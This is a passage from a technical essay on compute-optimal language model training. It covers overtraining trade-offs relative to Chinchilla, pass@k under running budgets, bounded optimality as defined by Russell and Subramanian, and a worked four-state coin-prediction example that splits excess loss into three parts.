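| 32 billion | 4.3 trillion | 136 | 8.3 × 10²³ | 64 billion | 3.2 trillion tokens | 14 trillion tokens |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 40 billion | 14 trillion tokens | 140 trillion tokens |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 30 billion | 57 trillion tokens | 1,500 trillion tokens |

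At 14 trillion tokens of use, the 20-billion-parameter model takes as many total operations as Chinchilla. A model with about 32 billion parameters would take about a third fewer than either, so a developer who expected that much use should choose that size. The 20-billion model takes the fewest operations only at about ten times that much use.

The table also shows that shrinking the model becomes a worse trade as the model gets smaller. Going from 70 billion parameters to 32 billion multiplies the training compute by 1.4 and divides the running compute by 2.2. Going from 20 billion to 15 billion multiplies the training compute by 3.5 and divides the running compute by only 1.3.

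There is a limit to how small the matching model can be, even with unlimited text. At the training optimum the data term is α/β times the size term, so the loss above the floor is $(1 + \alpha/\beta)\,A/N^{\alpha}$. A model with N′ parameters and unlimited text has no data term, and its loss above the floor is $A/N'^{\alpha}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{N}{N'} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha} \approx 7$$

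For Chinchilla, the limit is between 10 and 11 billion parameters. With the original constants the ratio would be about 10 instead of 7.

As S grows, the cheapest model approaches this limit, where it is the fully trained model of its size. Counting use in the bill therefore narrows the undertraining gap, and in the limit closes it. It does nothing about the recipe gap, because the search never leaves the recipe. (A developer might also get more out of a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs.)

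### Where the law overstates the value of extra text

The 20-billion example is an extrapolation, because it requires 800 tokens per parameter and Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all of their models on fewer than about 100.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. They trained only the smallest model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest only at 20. The loss and the error rate on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests kept falling throughout the range, but each further reduction took far more text than the one before.

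They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs, first using only those with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then adding longer ones. The fitted curves became flatter with each addition, so a law fitted at ordinary ratios predicts too much benefit from long training. The fitted constants also changed a lot. The floor E, for example, was 0.17 nats in the first fit and 1.45 in the fit to all the data. None of the fits matched the smallest model's long runs well.

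Bian and colleagues saw a similar failure in smaller models. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula only to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it predicted the losses of their test models less accurately than always guessing the average loss. Adding runs at 160 tokens per parameter for just one model size made the fit accurate.

An error of this kind has a large effect on the 20-billion example because its data term is only 0.031 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the original losses to a precision of about 0.01 nats. If the true loss is that much higher than the law predicts, the model would need about 48 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion. If it is 0.03 nats higher, practically no amount of text would be enough. Errors of this size are plausible. When Videau and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to predict runs with more text than any in the fit, its average error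 was 1.4% on one set of runs and 2.0% on another, or 0.03 to 0.04 nats at a loss near 2.

The break-even of 14 trillion tokens is therefore probably too low. The calculation is more reliable for the 32- and 40-billion-parameter models, which need much less training text and have ratios of tokens to parameters close to those Hoffmann and colleagues covered.

Sardana and colleagues also discuss De Vries's suggestion that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size can never match the Chinchilla model, however long it trains. For Chinchilla that would be 21 billion parameters, just above the size in the example. Sardana and colleagues found that the loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and concluded that their data did not support such a critical size. But the Chinchilla formula also has a critical size, at about a seventh of the Chinchilla size. Below it, the loss keeps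 falling with more training but approaches a limit above the Chinchilla model's loss. The evidence is therefore compatible with a critical size and doesn't settle where it is.

### What developers have done

Developers have overtrained their smaller models for years. These are some widely used open models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
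| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 140 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 290 | 14 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 860 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 890 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94 |

The last two columns of the table, tokens per parameter and the multiple of the recommended ratio, are easy to confuse. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives 290 as the multiple in its appendix. Bian and colleagues give multiples of 44 to 93 for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, which agree with the table.

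Many developers choose the largest model that fits in the memory of the device it has to run on, then train it on as much good text as they can get. Within one recipe, this is a practical way to get a good predictor for a fixed running budget. The refitted law gives a rough idea of how much the extra training helps. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio, has a data term of 0.166 nats. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, lowers the data term to 0.032 nats. This removes about four fifths of the undertraining gap but takes 94 times the training compute. These figures are only an illustration, because Meta used a different recipe and different text.

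The law's overestimate of the benefit of extra text also affects comparisons between models. Llama 3 8B was trained on 7.5 times as much text as Llama 2 7B and was a better model, but Meta also changed the architecture and the data. Sardana and colleagues warn that anyone using a standard scaling law would attribute too much of the improvement to the amount of text and too little to the other changes.

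### Drawing several answers to each question

In the calculations so far, the model answers each question once. Many systems now draw several answers and keep one, which multiplies the running cost. Roberts and colleagues added this to the choice of model size. They gave the developer two budgets, one for training and one for each token of use:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{run}}$$

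Here k is the number of samples, meaning independent attempts at the same question. On a fixed running budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The models were scored by pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on one attempt, its pass@k for that question is $1 - (1-p)^k$, and its score is the average over all questions.

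One of their two methods takes the logarithm of pass@k, turns it into a loss, and adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Since the running budget fixes k at $C_{\text{run}}/2N$, a larger model now has two disadvantages. It sees less text in training and gets fewer attempts in use. The same calculus as before gives the condition

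$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{\gamma G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

and the extra term on the right pushes the best size down. Their other method predicts pass@k directly, from a fitted distribution of how hard the questions are, and it recommends even smaller models.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 of these from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained the other 21, which were heavily overtrained, themselves. Then they compared the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style model on eight tests, giving both a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations and a running budget of 2 × 10⁹ operations per token.

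The overtrained model won on all eight tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model reached a pass@k of 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model reached 27.3%. Based on the budgets, the small model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and the large one about 21. On a set of easy science questions, the winning score was only 0.14%, against 0.07%, so the ranking there is weak evidence of useful ability.

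The running budget also determines how many attempts each model gets. On LAMBADA, the small model gets about 27 attempts per question and the large one about 2. If all the questions were equally hard, the small model would need to be right on only 2.5% of attempts to reach its score, while the large model would need about 13% to reach its own. Questions differ in difficulty, so these figures are not estimates of real accuracy, but they show that a model can score higher on pass@k while being much less accurate on any single attempt.

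Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. A person or program still has to identify the correct answer, but pass@k assumes this takes no effort and is done without mistakes. Roberts and colleagues didn't need this step because they calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the known correct answer. A program that picked at random from 27 options would get a pass@k of 64% with 27 attempts, even though its answers would give no information about which option is correct.

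Checking an answer takes little compute for some tasks. A programmer can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. For a missing word in a passage, judging the candidates is about as hard as producing one. Epoch AI reports estimates that repeated sampling can replace up to about three orders of magnitude of training compute when checking takes little compute, but only about one when checking takes a lot. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest that sampling was slow to catch on for language models partly because, in many early applications, checking an answer was not much easier than writing one.

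Pass@k also differs from log loss. Drawing 27 samples from a model doesn't raise the probability it assigns to the correct word, so the best model for pass@k under a running budget can be a poor predictor under the same budget. Any argument that relies on good prediction therefore requires evidence about log loss.

The size of the recommended shift is also uncertain. When fitted only to the 85 ordinary models, the two methods predicted the overtrained ones with errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Roberts and colleagues extended their recommendations to training budgets of 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times the largest budget they tested. After they fine-tuned the models on particular tasks, the best overtrained models still did better, though the recommended amount of overtraining was smaller. On a set of science exam questions, for example, an 84-million-parameter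 model scored 66.8% after one kind of fine-tuning, while a Chinchilla-style model four times larger scored 57.6%.

### Trading training for search in board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early measurement of how training compute and running compute can substitute for each other. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. It combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible future moves. A larger search makes the program play better but uses more compute at every move.

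Jones trained programs using searches of 64 positions, then had the finished programs play using searches of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, programs trained with ten times as much compute needed about 15 times less compute to play at the same strength. This rate held until the search had shrunk to a single position, at which point the network chooses moves without searching ahead.

He had expected play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that the two kinds of compute were so nearly interchangeable. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all of them. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), later work on Connect Four and Pentago found similar gains in strength from training compute.

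Epoch AI uses such exchange rates to work out how to divide compute between training and running a model. Suppose that raising training compute by β orders of magnitude lets a developer cut running compute by α orders of magnitude without losing performance. Total compute is lowest when a small trade in either direction leaves it unchanged, which happens when α times the running compute equals β times the training compute. The developer should then use a fraction α/(α+β) of the total for training. With Jones's rate, β is 1 and α is about 1.2, so training should get about 54%. Epoch AI argues from similar estimates for language models that laboratories should use roughly equal amounts of compute for training and running.

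For overtraining, that holds only over part of the range. In the earlier table, running the model and training it take about the same compute when 32 billion parameters is the best choice. When 20 billion is the best choice, running the model takes nearly three times as much compute as training it, because further overtraining would save too little running compute to justify the extra training. Epoch AI notes that running a model can take most of the compute if developers have exhausted every known way to reduce it.

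### Models of equal size can differ in running cost

All of these calculations use 2N as the compute needed to run a model, but two models with the same number of parameters can take very different amounts of time to answer. Bian and colleagues measured up to 3.5-fold differences in speed between models of the same size. They also found that one open model with about a billion parameters was slower than another with 14 billion.

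Much of the difference comes from the shape of the network. A chip has to work through the layers one after another, but it can do the calculations within a layer in parallel. A network with many narrow layers is therefore slower than one with a few wide layers and the same number of parameters.

To use this, they added a factor to the Chinchilla formula that depends on the ratio of width to number of layers, and fitted the new formula on models with 80 million to 339 million parameters. It predicted the losses of larger models to within 1.2%, while the old one was off by 2.7% to 4.1%. They then trained three models of about a billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens. The 24-layer model took 3.61 seconds to produce a test answer, and the wider 12-layer model took 1.96 seconds. Both had the same average accuracy.

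Both models use about 2N operations per token, so they have the same running budget by the usual count of operations, but they differ in running time. The measurements come from a single chip handling one request at a time, and the ranking could differ on a server that handles many requests at once. A claim that a model is the best for its running budget should therefore include the machine and the unit, such as operations, memory, seconds or money.

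### Two more uses of "compute-optimal"

Researchers have also applied the term to choices that have nothing to do with the size of a model or its training text.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) study how a trained model should use a fixed amount of computation to answer one question. The model can write many independent answers, revise one answer repeatedly, or search step by step while a second model, called a verifier, scores partial solutions. Their "test-time compute-optimal" strategy consists of the settings that give the highest accuracy on that question within the budget. *SETS* (2025) uses a similar definition but picks one group of settings for a whole dataset.

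The definition refers to the correct answer, which a user doesn't have. Snell and colleagues approximated it by sorting 500 competition mathematics problems into five difficulty levels, based on how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and choosing the best strategy for each level. In a more realistic version, they judged difficulty by the verifier's scores instead of the true answers. Neither version counted the computation used for the 2,048 attempts. Choosing a strategy by difficulty level matched or beat drawing many answers and keeping the one the verifier scored highest, while using up to four times less computation.

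They also compared the smaller model with one about 14 times larger that answered once. Using extra compute to run the smaller model often worked better on easier problems, or when running the model would take little compute compared with training it. On the hardest problems, the extra compute helped very little and the larger model was better. Their experience with verifiers is also a reason to be cautious about pass@k. Their first verifier, trained on a public set of human-labelled solutions, gave high scores to wrong answers so readily that they had to train another by a different method.

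The other use concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) fixed a budget of total attempts and compared ways to divide it between problems per batch, attempts per problem and update steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, at 512 on their easier problems and sooner on the harder ones. It also depended on the starting model and the number of training problems. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number was 256.

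In each of these studies, the researchers chose among settings of a recipe they had already fixed, so none measured the recipe gap.

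## Defining the best predictor for a fixed running budget

The recipe gap is measured against the best program that a running budget allows, so that program has to be defined first. Russell and Subramanian defined such an optimum in 1995 for agents that act. Their definition can also be applied to prediction, but this requires choices about the machine, the budget and the source that people often leave unstated.

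### The best program instead of the best action

Russell and Subramanian start from the classical ideal of rationality. An agent function is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. A perfectly rational agent follows the best such rule:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \underset{f}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Here **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the agent's average score across them. The search covers every function, including those no computer could evaluate in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times longer than the rules allow, so it would lose on time.

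Russell and Subramanian therefore search over programs instead of functions. A machine M can run a finite set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$, and a bounded-optimal agent runs the best of them:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal. Every candidate runs on the machine, so a bounded-optimal program is always possible to run.

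Others had worked on the same problem. The economist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality and mostly studied agents that stop deliberating once they find a good enough option. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described "type II" rationality, which counts the cost of deliberation when maximizing expected utility. As Russell and Subramanian read him, Good looks for the best deliberation for each decision, and finding it can take more computation than the decision itself. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, lists "bounded optimality" among the desirable properties of a reasoning system, along with a value that approaches the unrestricted optimum as resources grow.

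Exact optimality is hard to prove for anything complicated, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the worst score of program l over environments of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times faster than M. The program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

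A program that meets this definition would do at least as well as any rival, however complex the environment, if it ran on a machine k times faster than the rival's.

One of their constructions shows where such a constant comes from. Suppose a program has to act by a deadline its designer doesn't know. The designer can run, in turn, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the true deadline is t, one of these programs was built for a deadline between t and 2t. Running it and all the shorter ones takes less than 4t, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing the deadline.

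A model's distance from the optimum can also be measured in computation instead of loss. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 to 11 billion parameters and unlimited training text would match Chinchilla's loss. Chinchilla therefore uses at least six times the operations per token that its loss requires, if the formula holds for unlimited training text. Measured in loss, the same gap is only 0.075 nats. This comparison covers only one budget, so it provides no information about the constant k, which has to hold at every level of complexity.

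### Carrying the definition over to prediction

For a predictor, the environment is a source of text and the score is log loss with the sign reversed. Let μ be the source, and let $\mathcal{P}_M(t, m, \ell)$ be the set of programs that run on machine M with at most t operations per token, at most m bits of working memory and a length of at most ℓ bits. The lowest loss for that running budget is

$$L^*_M(t, m, \ell) = \min_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}_M(t,m,\ell)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right]$$

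The bounded-optimal predictor is the program that achieves the lowest loss within the three limits. As all three limits go to infinity, this loss approaches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which corresponds to the perfectly rational agent.

Working memory is easiest to define by treating the predictor as a state machine. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) describes the machine by a set of states written as bit strings, a starting state, a function that updates the state after each symbol, and a function that turns the state into a prediction. The memory used is the length of the longest state. The paper scores predictors by how many symbols they get wrong. To use log loss instead, the prediction function must return probabilities.

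**E** and M were explicit in the 1995 definition, and a claim about the best predictor needs the same details.

The choice of machine matters because it determines which resources the predictor can use without their counting toward the budget. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, review what one can infer from data with a fixed number of memory states. They require the rules for updating the state to stay the same over time. If the rules could change with time, the predictor would in effect have a clock that was not counted as memory. Three states would then be enough to decide between two hypotheses with as small an error as one likes. Storing the clock in memory would take about 20 bits for a million observations.

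A budget can apply to each token or to the whole answer. A strict limit per token allows a predictor as many operations for the last letters of a common word as for the result of a long multiplication. If the same limit applies to the average instead, the predictor can use fewer operations on the easy token and more on the hard one, so the best loss is never worse and can be better. The difference is large for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A budget per answer suits them better because they use many tokens on some questions and few on others.

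The designer can also penalize computation instead of capping it. Russell and Subramanian work out both cases for a machine that chooses among decision procedures with known running times and quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure whose quality minus total time penalty is highest. A reasoning model that determines when to stop is closer to the second case, where the best program depends on the size of the penalty.

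The best kind of program can also change with the budget. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a row of cells after many steps of a fixed updating rule. One version predicted the final row directly, while another wrote out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct version described the data better overall, apparently by learning a growing collection of shortcuts. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step version suddenly overtook it with a much simpler program. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned the rule itself.

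Log loss is hard to calculate exactly when a model reasons before answering, because the probability it gives to an answer is an average over all the reasoning drafts it might have written. Nobody can calculate that average in full for long drafts. Scoring a single draft instead gives a higher loss on average. For example, if half the drafts lead the model to give the right answer a probability of 90% and the other half 10%, the average probability is 50% and the loss is 1 bit, but the average loss over single drafts is 1.74 bits.

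The definition has to fix a source of text, because a program that is best for one kind of text can be poor for another. For a published benchmark, the source is roughly the process that produced the test documents. Nobody has written down the distribution of "natural language" in general, so the best predictor for it is well defined only relative to a stated collection of text.

Without the limit on length, the other limits have almost no effect. A program could store a table with the Bayes-optimal probabilities for every possible recent context, and it would need only a few operations to find the right row, however hard the row was to calculate. With no limit on length, a large enough table would therefore be the best program for nearly any time limit. With Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a table covering the previous two tokens has about 3.3 × 10¹³ entries and would fill some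 66 terabytes at two bytes each. Covering ten tokens takes about 3.6 × 10⁴⁹ entries. A real machine has to store the program, so in practice its length counts towards the memory budget, as Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters do.

### A coin and four memory states

We can calculate all of this for a small example. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The predictor isn't told which coin was picked, and it can carry only two bits of memory (four possible states) from one toss to the next. Its score is its long-run average loss per toss.

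A predictor with unlimited memory eventually identifies its coin with near certainty, and its loss approaches 0.722 bits, the entropy of a coin with an 80:20 bias.

One way to use four states is to remember the last two tosses. After two heads, the odds are 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1, that this is the coin that favours heads, so the best prediction is a 76.5% chance of heads. After two tails, it is 23.5%. After one of each, the evidence cancels out and the best prediction is 50%. The loss is 0.787 bits when the last two tosses match, which happens 68% of the time, and 1 bit otherwise, so the average is 0.855 bits per toss.

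Another way is to use the states as a counter from 1 to 4. Heads moves it up by one and tails moves it down by one, but it stays put if the move would take it past either end. With the coin that favours heads, the counter spends four times as long in each state as in the one below it, so it spends 1/85, 4/85, 16/85 and 64/85 of its time in states 1 to 4. The other coin gives the same shares in reverse. The odds for the heads coin are therefore 64 to 1 in state 4 and 4 to 1 in state 3, and the best predicted probabilities of heads are 79.1% and 68%. The average loss is 0.779 bits.

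The counter does better because it keeps the right information. Each head multiplies the odds by four and each tail divides them by four, so the number of heads minus the number of tails is all that any predictor needs. The counter stores a capped version of that difference, while the other design forgets everything but the last two tosses. Longer counters come close to the limit quickly:

| Predictor | States | Bits per toss | Excess over unlimited memory |
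|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 2 | 0.904 | 0.182 |
| Counter | 3 | 0.828 | 0.106 |
| Last two tosses | 4 | 0.855 | 0.133 |
| Counter | 4 | 0.779 | 0.057 |
| Counter | 8 | 0.726 | 0.004 |
| Unlimited memory | | 0.722 | 0 |

Suppose a developer chooses the design that remembers two tosses and trains it. Training can change only the four probabilities it predicts, one for each state. With more data, these settle at 76.5%, 50%, 50% and 23.5%, and the loss settles at 0.855 bits. Unlimited data can't lower the loss to 0.779 bits, because changing those probabilities can't make the machine count. Even a counter with only three states would have a lower loss than this design.

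A four-state machine with access to random numbers can do better than the counter, because it can be made less likely to leave either end. Suppose that in state 4 it ignores nine out of ten tails, chosen at random, and in state 1 it ignores nine out of ten heads. The odds at the ends are still 64 to 1, but the machine spends 97% of its time there instead of 76%, and the loss falls to 0.745 bits. Ignoring a larger share takes the loss towards 0.740, but a machine that ignored all of them would stay forever at whichever end it reached first, even if it was the wrong one. This family therefore has no best machine, since any share short of all can be raised to lower the loss further.

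Such cases explain why formal definitions make the set of programs finite, since a finite set always has a member with the lowest loss. *Rauzy dimension and finite-state dimension* (2024) limits its predictors to k states and rounds every probability to a multiple of $2^{-k}$, which leaves a finite number of predictors. The limit on program length makes $\mathcal{P}_M(t, m, \ell)$ finite too.

### An optimum that nobody can afford to find

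In the coin example, a computer could find the best machine that uses no random numbers by trying them all. Each of the four states needs a next state for heads and one for tails, so there are 4⁸, or 65,536, ways to connect them. *Prediction with Restricted Resources and Finite Automata* (2008) gives $(2k)^{2k}/k!$ as an example of how fast the number of k-state machines grows when each also outputs a bit. That is about 700,000 machines for four states and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for ten.

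Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits, and there are about $2^{1{,}120{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ programs of that length. Finzi and colleagues call a direct search over programs intractable and restrict themselves to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, uses the loss to adjust one network's parameters and tries only a vanishingly small fraction of the programs of that length.

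The definition does not count the computation used to search for the predictor. Similarly, in Russell and Subramanian's treatment, a separate algorithm learns the agent's decision procedures and outputs the finished program. They raise the question of an agent that has to learn while it runs, but leave it open.

Because the definition doesn't limit the search for a predictor, the best one may be impossible to find in practice. Suppose a source encrypts every document with the same key. A program that stores the key, which takes a few thousand bits, can decrypt each document with little computation and predict it as well as plain text. That program fits the running budget, so the bounded-optimal predictor does at least as well, even if working out the key from the documents would take longer than the age of the universe. A real model could be far from the bounded-optimal predictor on such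 a source, and no training method would ever close the gap. It is unknown how much of ordinary text is like this. Most of it contains no ciphers, but it does contain the results of long calculations and the consequences of facts that nobody wrote down.

The mail-sorting machine from 1995 is a more ordinary case, in which a better program was available. Earlier engineers had used a single neural network to read the postcode on each letter. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that ran a sequence of networks, from quick to slow, until the next letter arrived. At the best sorting speed, the sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware, an improvement that a designer could not have found by tuning single networks alone.

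### Two related definitions

Two other groups have defined the best prediction under limited computation, and their definitions differ from this one mainly in how they treat length and training.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of models an observer is allowed to use. Their conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest expected log loss within the family when the observer predicts Y from X:

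$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

If the family $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the ordinary entropy. Enlarging the family never raises the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy. The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X lowers the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy. For example, an encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in the classical sense, but an observer limited to ordinary language processing gets almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas in classical theory no computation can create information.

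If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of programs that fit a running budget, the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of the next token given the earlier ones is the bounded-optimal loss for that token. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, provided the family isn't too complex and the log probabilities are bounded. The proof assumes that someone has found the best model in the family for that sample, which remains difficult. In practice, they suggest gradient descent, which finds a good model but not necessarily the best one. Any shortfall makes the estimated entropy too high.

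Finzi and colleagues object that $\mathcal{V}$-entropy limits only the time taken to use a model and ignores the time taken to find it, so the optimum can be a model trained on infinite data. They add the length of the program to the loss. Among programs P that can both generate data and calculate its probability within T steps, they choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

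where X is an entire dataset. This is the shortest description of the data under a time limit: first the program, then whatever the program fails to predict. They call the length of the winning program the "epiplexity" of the data and the remaining loss its time-bounded entropy. The time limit matters most for pseudorandom data, which a short program generates from a short random seed but no fast program can tell from coin tosses.

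To estimate the two parts, Finzi and colleagues describe a trained network by the training that produced it, which usually takes far fewer bits than listing its parameters. The program then has to repeat the training before it can predict. With N parameters, D training tokens and S tokens to predict, its running time is 6ND + 2NS operations, the same total that Sardana and colleagues minimized when they counted inference as well as training.

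This changes how much training is best. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss during training falls as $B/D^{\beta}$ once the network is large enough for the size term to vanish. One of their estimates of the program's length is the area between the training curve and its final value:

$$\int_0^D \left(\frac{B}{u^{\beta}} - \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) du = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, B\, D^{1-\beta}$$

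Adding the loss on the tokens to be predicted, $S \cdot B/D^{\beta}$, and setting the derivative to zero gives D = S. So even with unlimited computation, the best description trains on only as many tokens as it has to predict, because further training would add more bits to the program than it saved on the data. The bounded-optimal predictor has no such stopping point, because its length is capped but not otherwise penalized.

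| Definition | What it minimizes | Program length | Training or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-optimal predictor | Expected log loss | Capped | Free |
| Xu and colleagues | Expected log loss | Set by the choice of family | Free |
| Finzi and colleagues | Program length plus expected log loss | Charged bit for bit | Charged when the program rebuilds its parameters by training |

The last entry covers less than it may seem to. In the encrypted documents example, Finzi and colleagues' formula would count a few thousand bits for the stored key but not the effort of finding it. Their practical estimates avoid this problem because they consider only networks that someone has trained.

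The definition of Finzi and colleagues is more natural for judging whether a developer made good use of all the computation. It is less suitable for judging whether any program with the same running budget could predict much better, because it excludes some programs for reasons unrelated to running them. The bounded-optimal predictor addresses that question directly, but nobody can calculate the answer for real text.

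### Three parts of the excess loss

With both optima defined, a model's excess loss divides exactly into three parts. Let $L_{\infty}$ be the loss that the same recipe and model size would approach with unlimited data. Then

$$L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{Bayes}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{model}} - L_{\infty})}_{\text{undertraining gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\infty} - L_{\text{bounded}})}_{\text{recipe gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{bounded}} - L_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{cost of the running budget}}$$

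None of the parts can be negative, because more data only lowers the loss and the fully trained model is one of the programs that fit the budget.

All three quantities can be calculated for the coin example. Suppose the developer stops training the machine that remembers two tosses when it predicts 70% heads after two heads and 30% after two tails. Its loss is then 0.865 bits. More data would lower that to 0.855, so the undertraining gap is 0.010. If the counter is the best machine, the recipe gap is 0.077 and the four-state limit adds 0.057 (each figure is rounded separately). If the machine may use random numbers, a loss of 0.740 replaces the counter's 0.779. The recipe gap then rises to at least 0.115, and the loss added by the four-state limit falls to at most 0.018.

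That change affected only the list of programs in the comparison, not the trained predictor or its total excess of 0.144 bits. Likewise, counting only transformers as rivals to a language model will give a smaller recipe gap and a larger unavoidable excess than allowing any program. A figure for the recipe gap means little unless it is reported with the machine, the budget and the set of programs.

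The recipe gap can come from two failures. The architecture may be unable to express the best program, as with the machine that remembers two tosses. Or training may never find a much better program that the architecture can express, even with unlimited data. If the developer had allowed training to change the connections between the states, and training had still produced a machine that remembers two tosses, the whole gap of 0.077 bits would be a failure of training. The best model that the architecture can express, whether or not training finds it, divides the gap between the two failures. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) points out that the best model in a fixed class resembles a bounded-optimal program, except that it is limited by what the class can express and not by computation.

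For Chinchilla, the refitted formula estimates only one of the three parts, the undertraining gap, at about 0.075 nats. The other two are mixed in the size term and perhaps in the fitted floor E. Separating them requires evidence from outside the recipe, such as a source whose best predictor is known or a better program for the same budget.

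## Measuring the gap on data whose best predictor is known

Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal loss for ordinary text, but researchers can calculate it for some synthetic data. They write a program that generates random sequences by fixed rules, work out the best possible predictions from those rules, train networks on the sequences, and compare each network's loss with that of the best predictions. The difference is the network's excess loss, which they can measure without fitting a curve or guessing the entropy of text.

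The sequences usually come from a family of sources. For each sequence, the generator draws hidden settings θ, such as the bias of a coin, and then draws tokens using those settings. A network can't memorize θ, because every sequence has a new one. It can learn which settings are common and how to infer them from the tokens so far. The Bayes-optimal predictor knows the family and the probability π of each setting, but not the θ behind the current sequence. It averages over all the possibilities:

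$$Q_B(b \mid x^t) = \frac{\int P_\theta(x^t b)\,\pi(d\theta)}{\int P_\theta(x^t)\,\pi(d\theta)}$$

Here $x^t$ is the sequence so far and b is a candidate for the next token. On sequences from this family, any other predictor Q has an expected excess loss of

$$\Delta(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{Q_B(X_{t+1} \mid X^t)}{Q(X_{t+1} \mid X^t)}\right] \ge 0$$

and this gap is zero only if Q gives the same probabilities as Bayes.

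The best prediction depends on π as well as the tokens. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times in a row. If its bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best prediction for the next toss is an 11 in 12 chance of heads, or about 92%. If the coin must favour either heads or tails by 80 to 20, the best prediction is a chance of almost exactly 80%.

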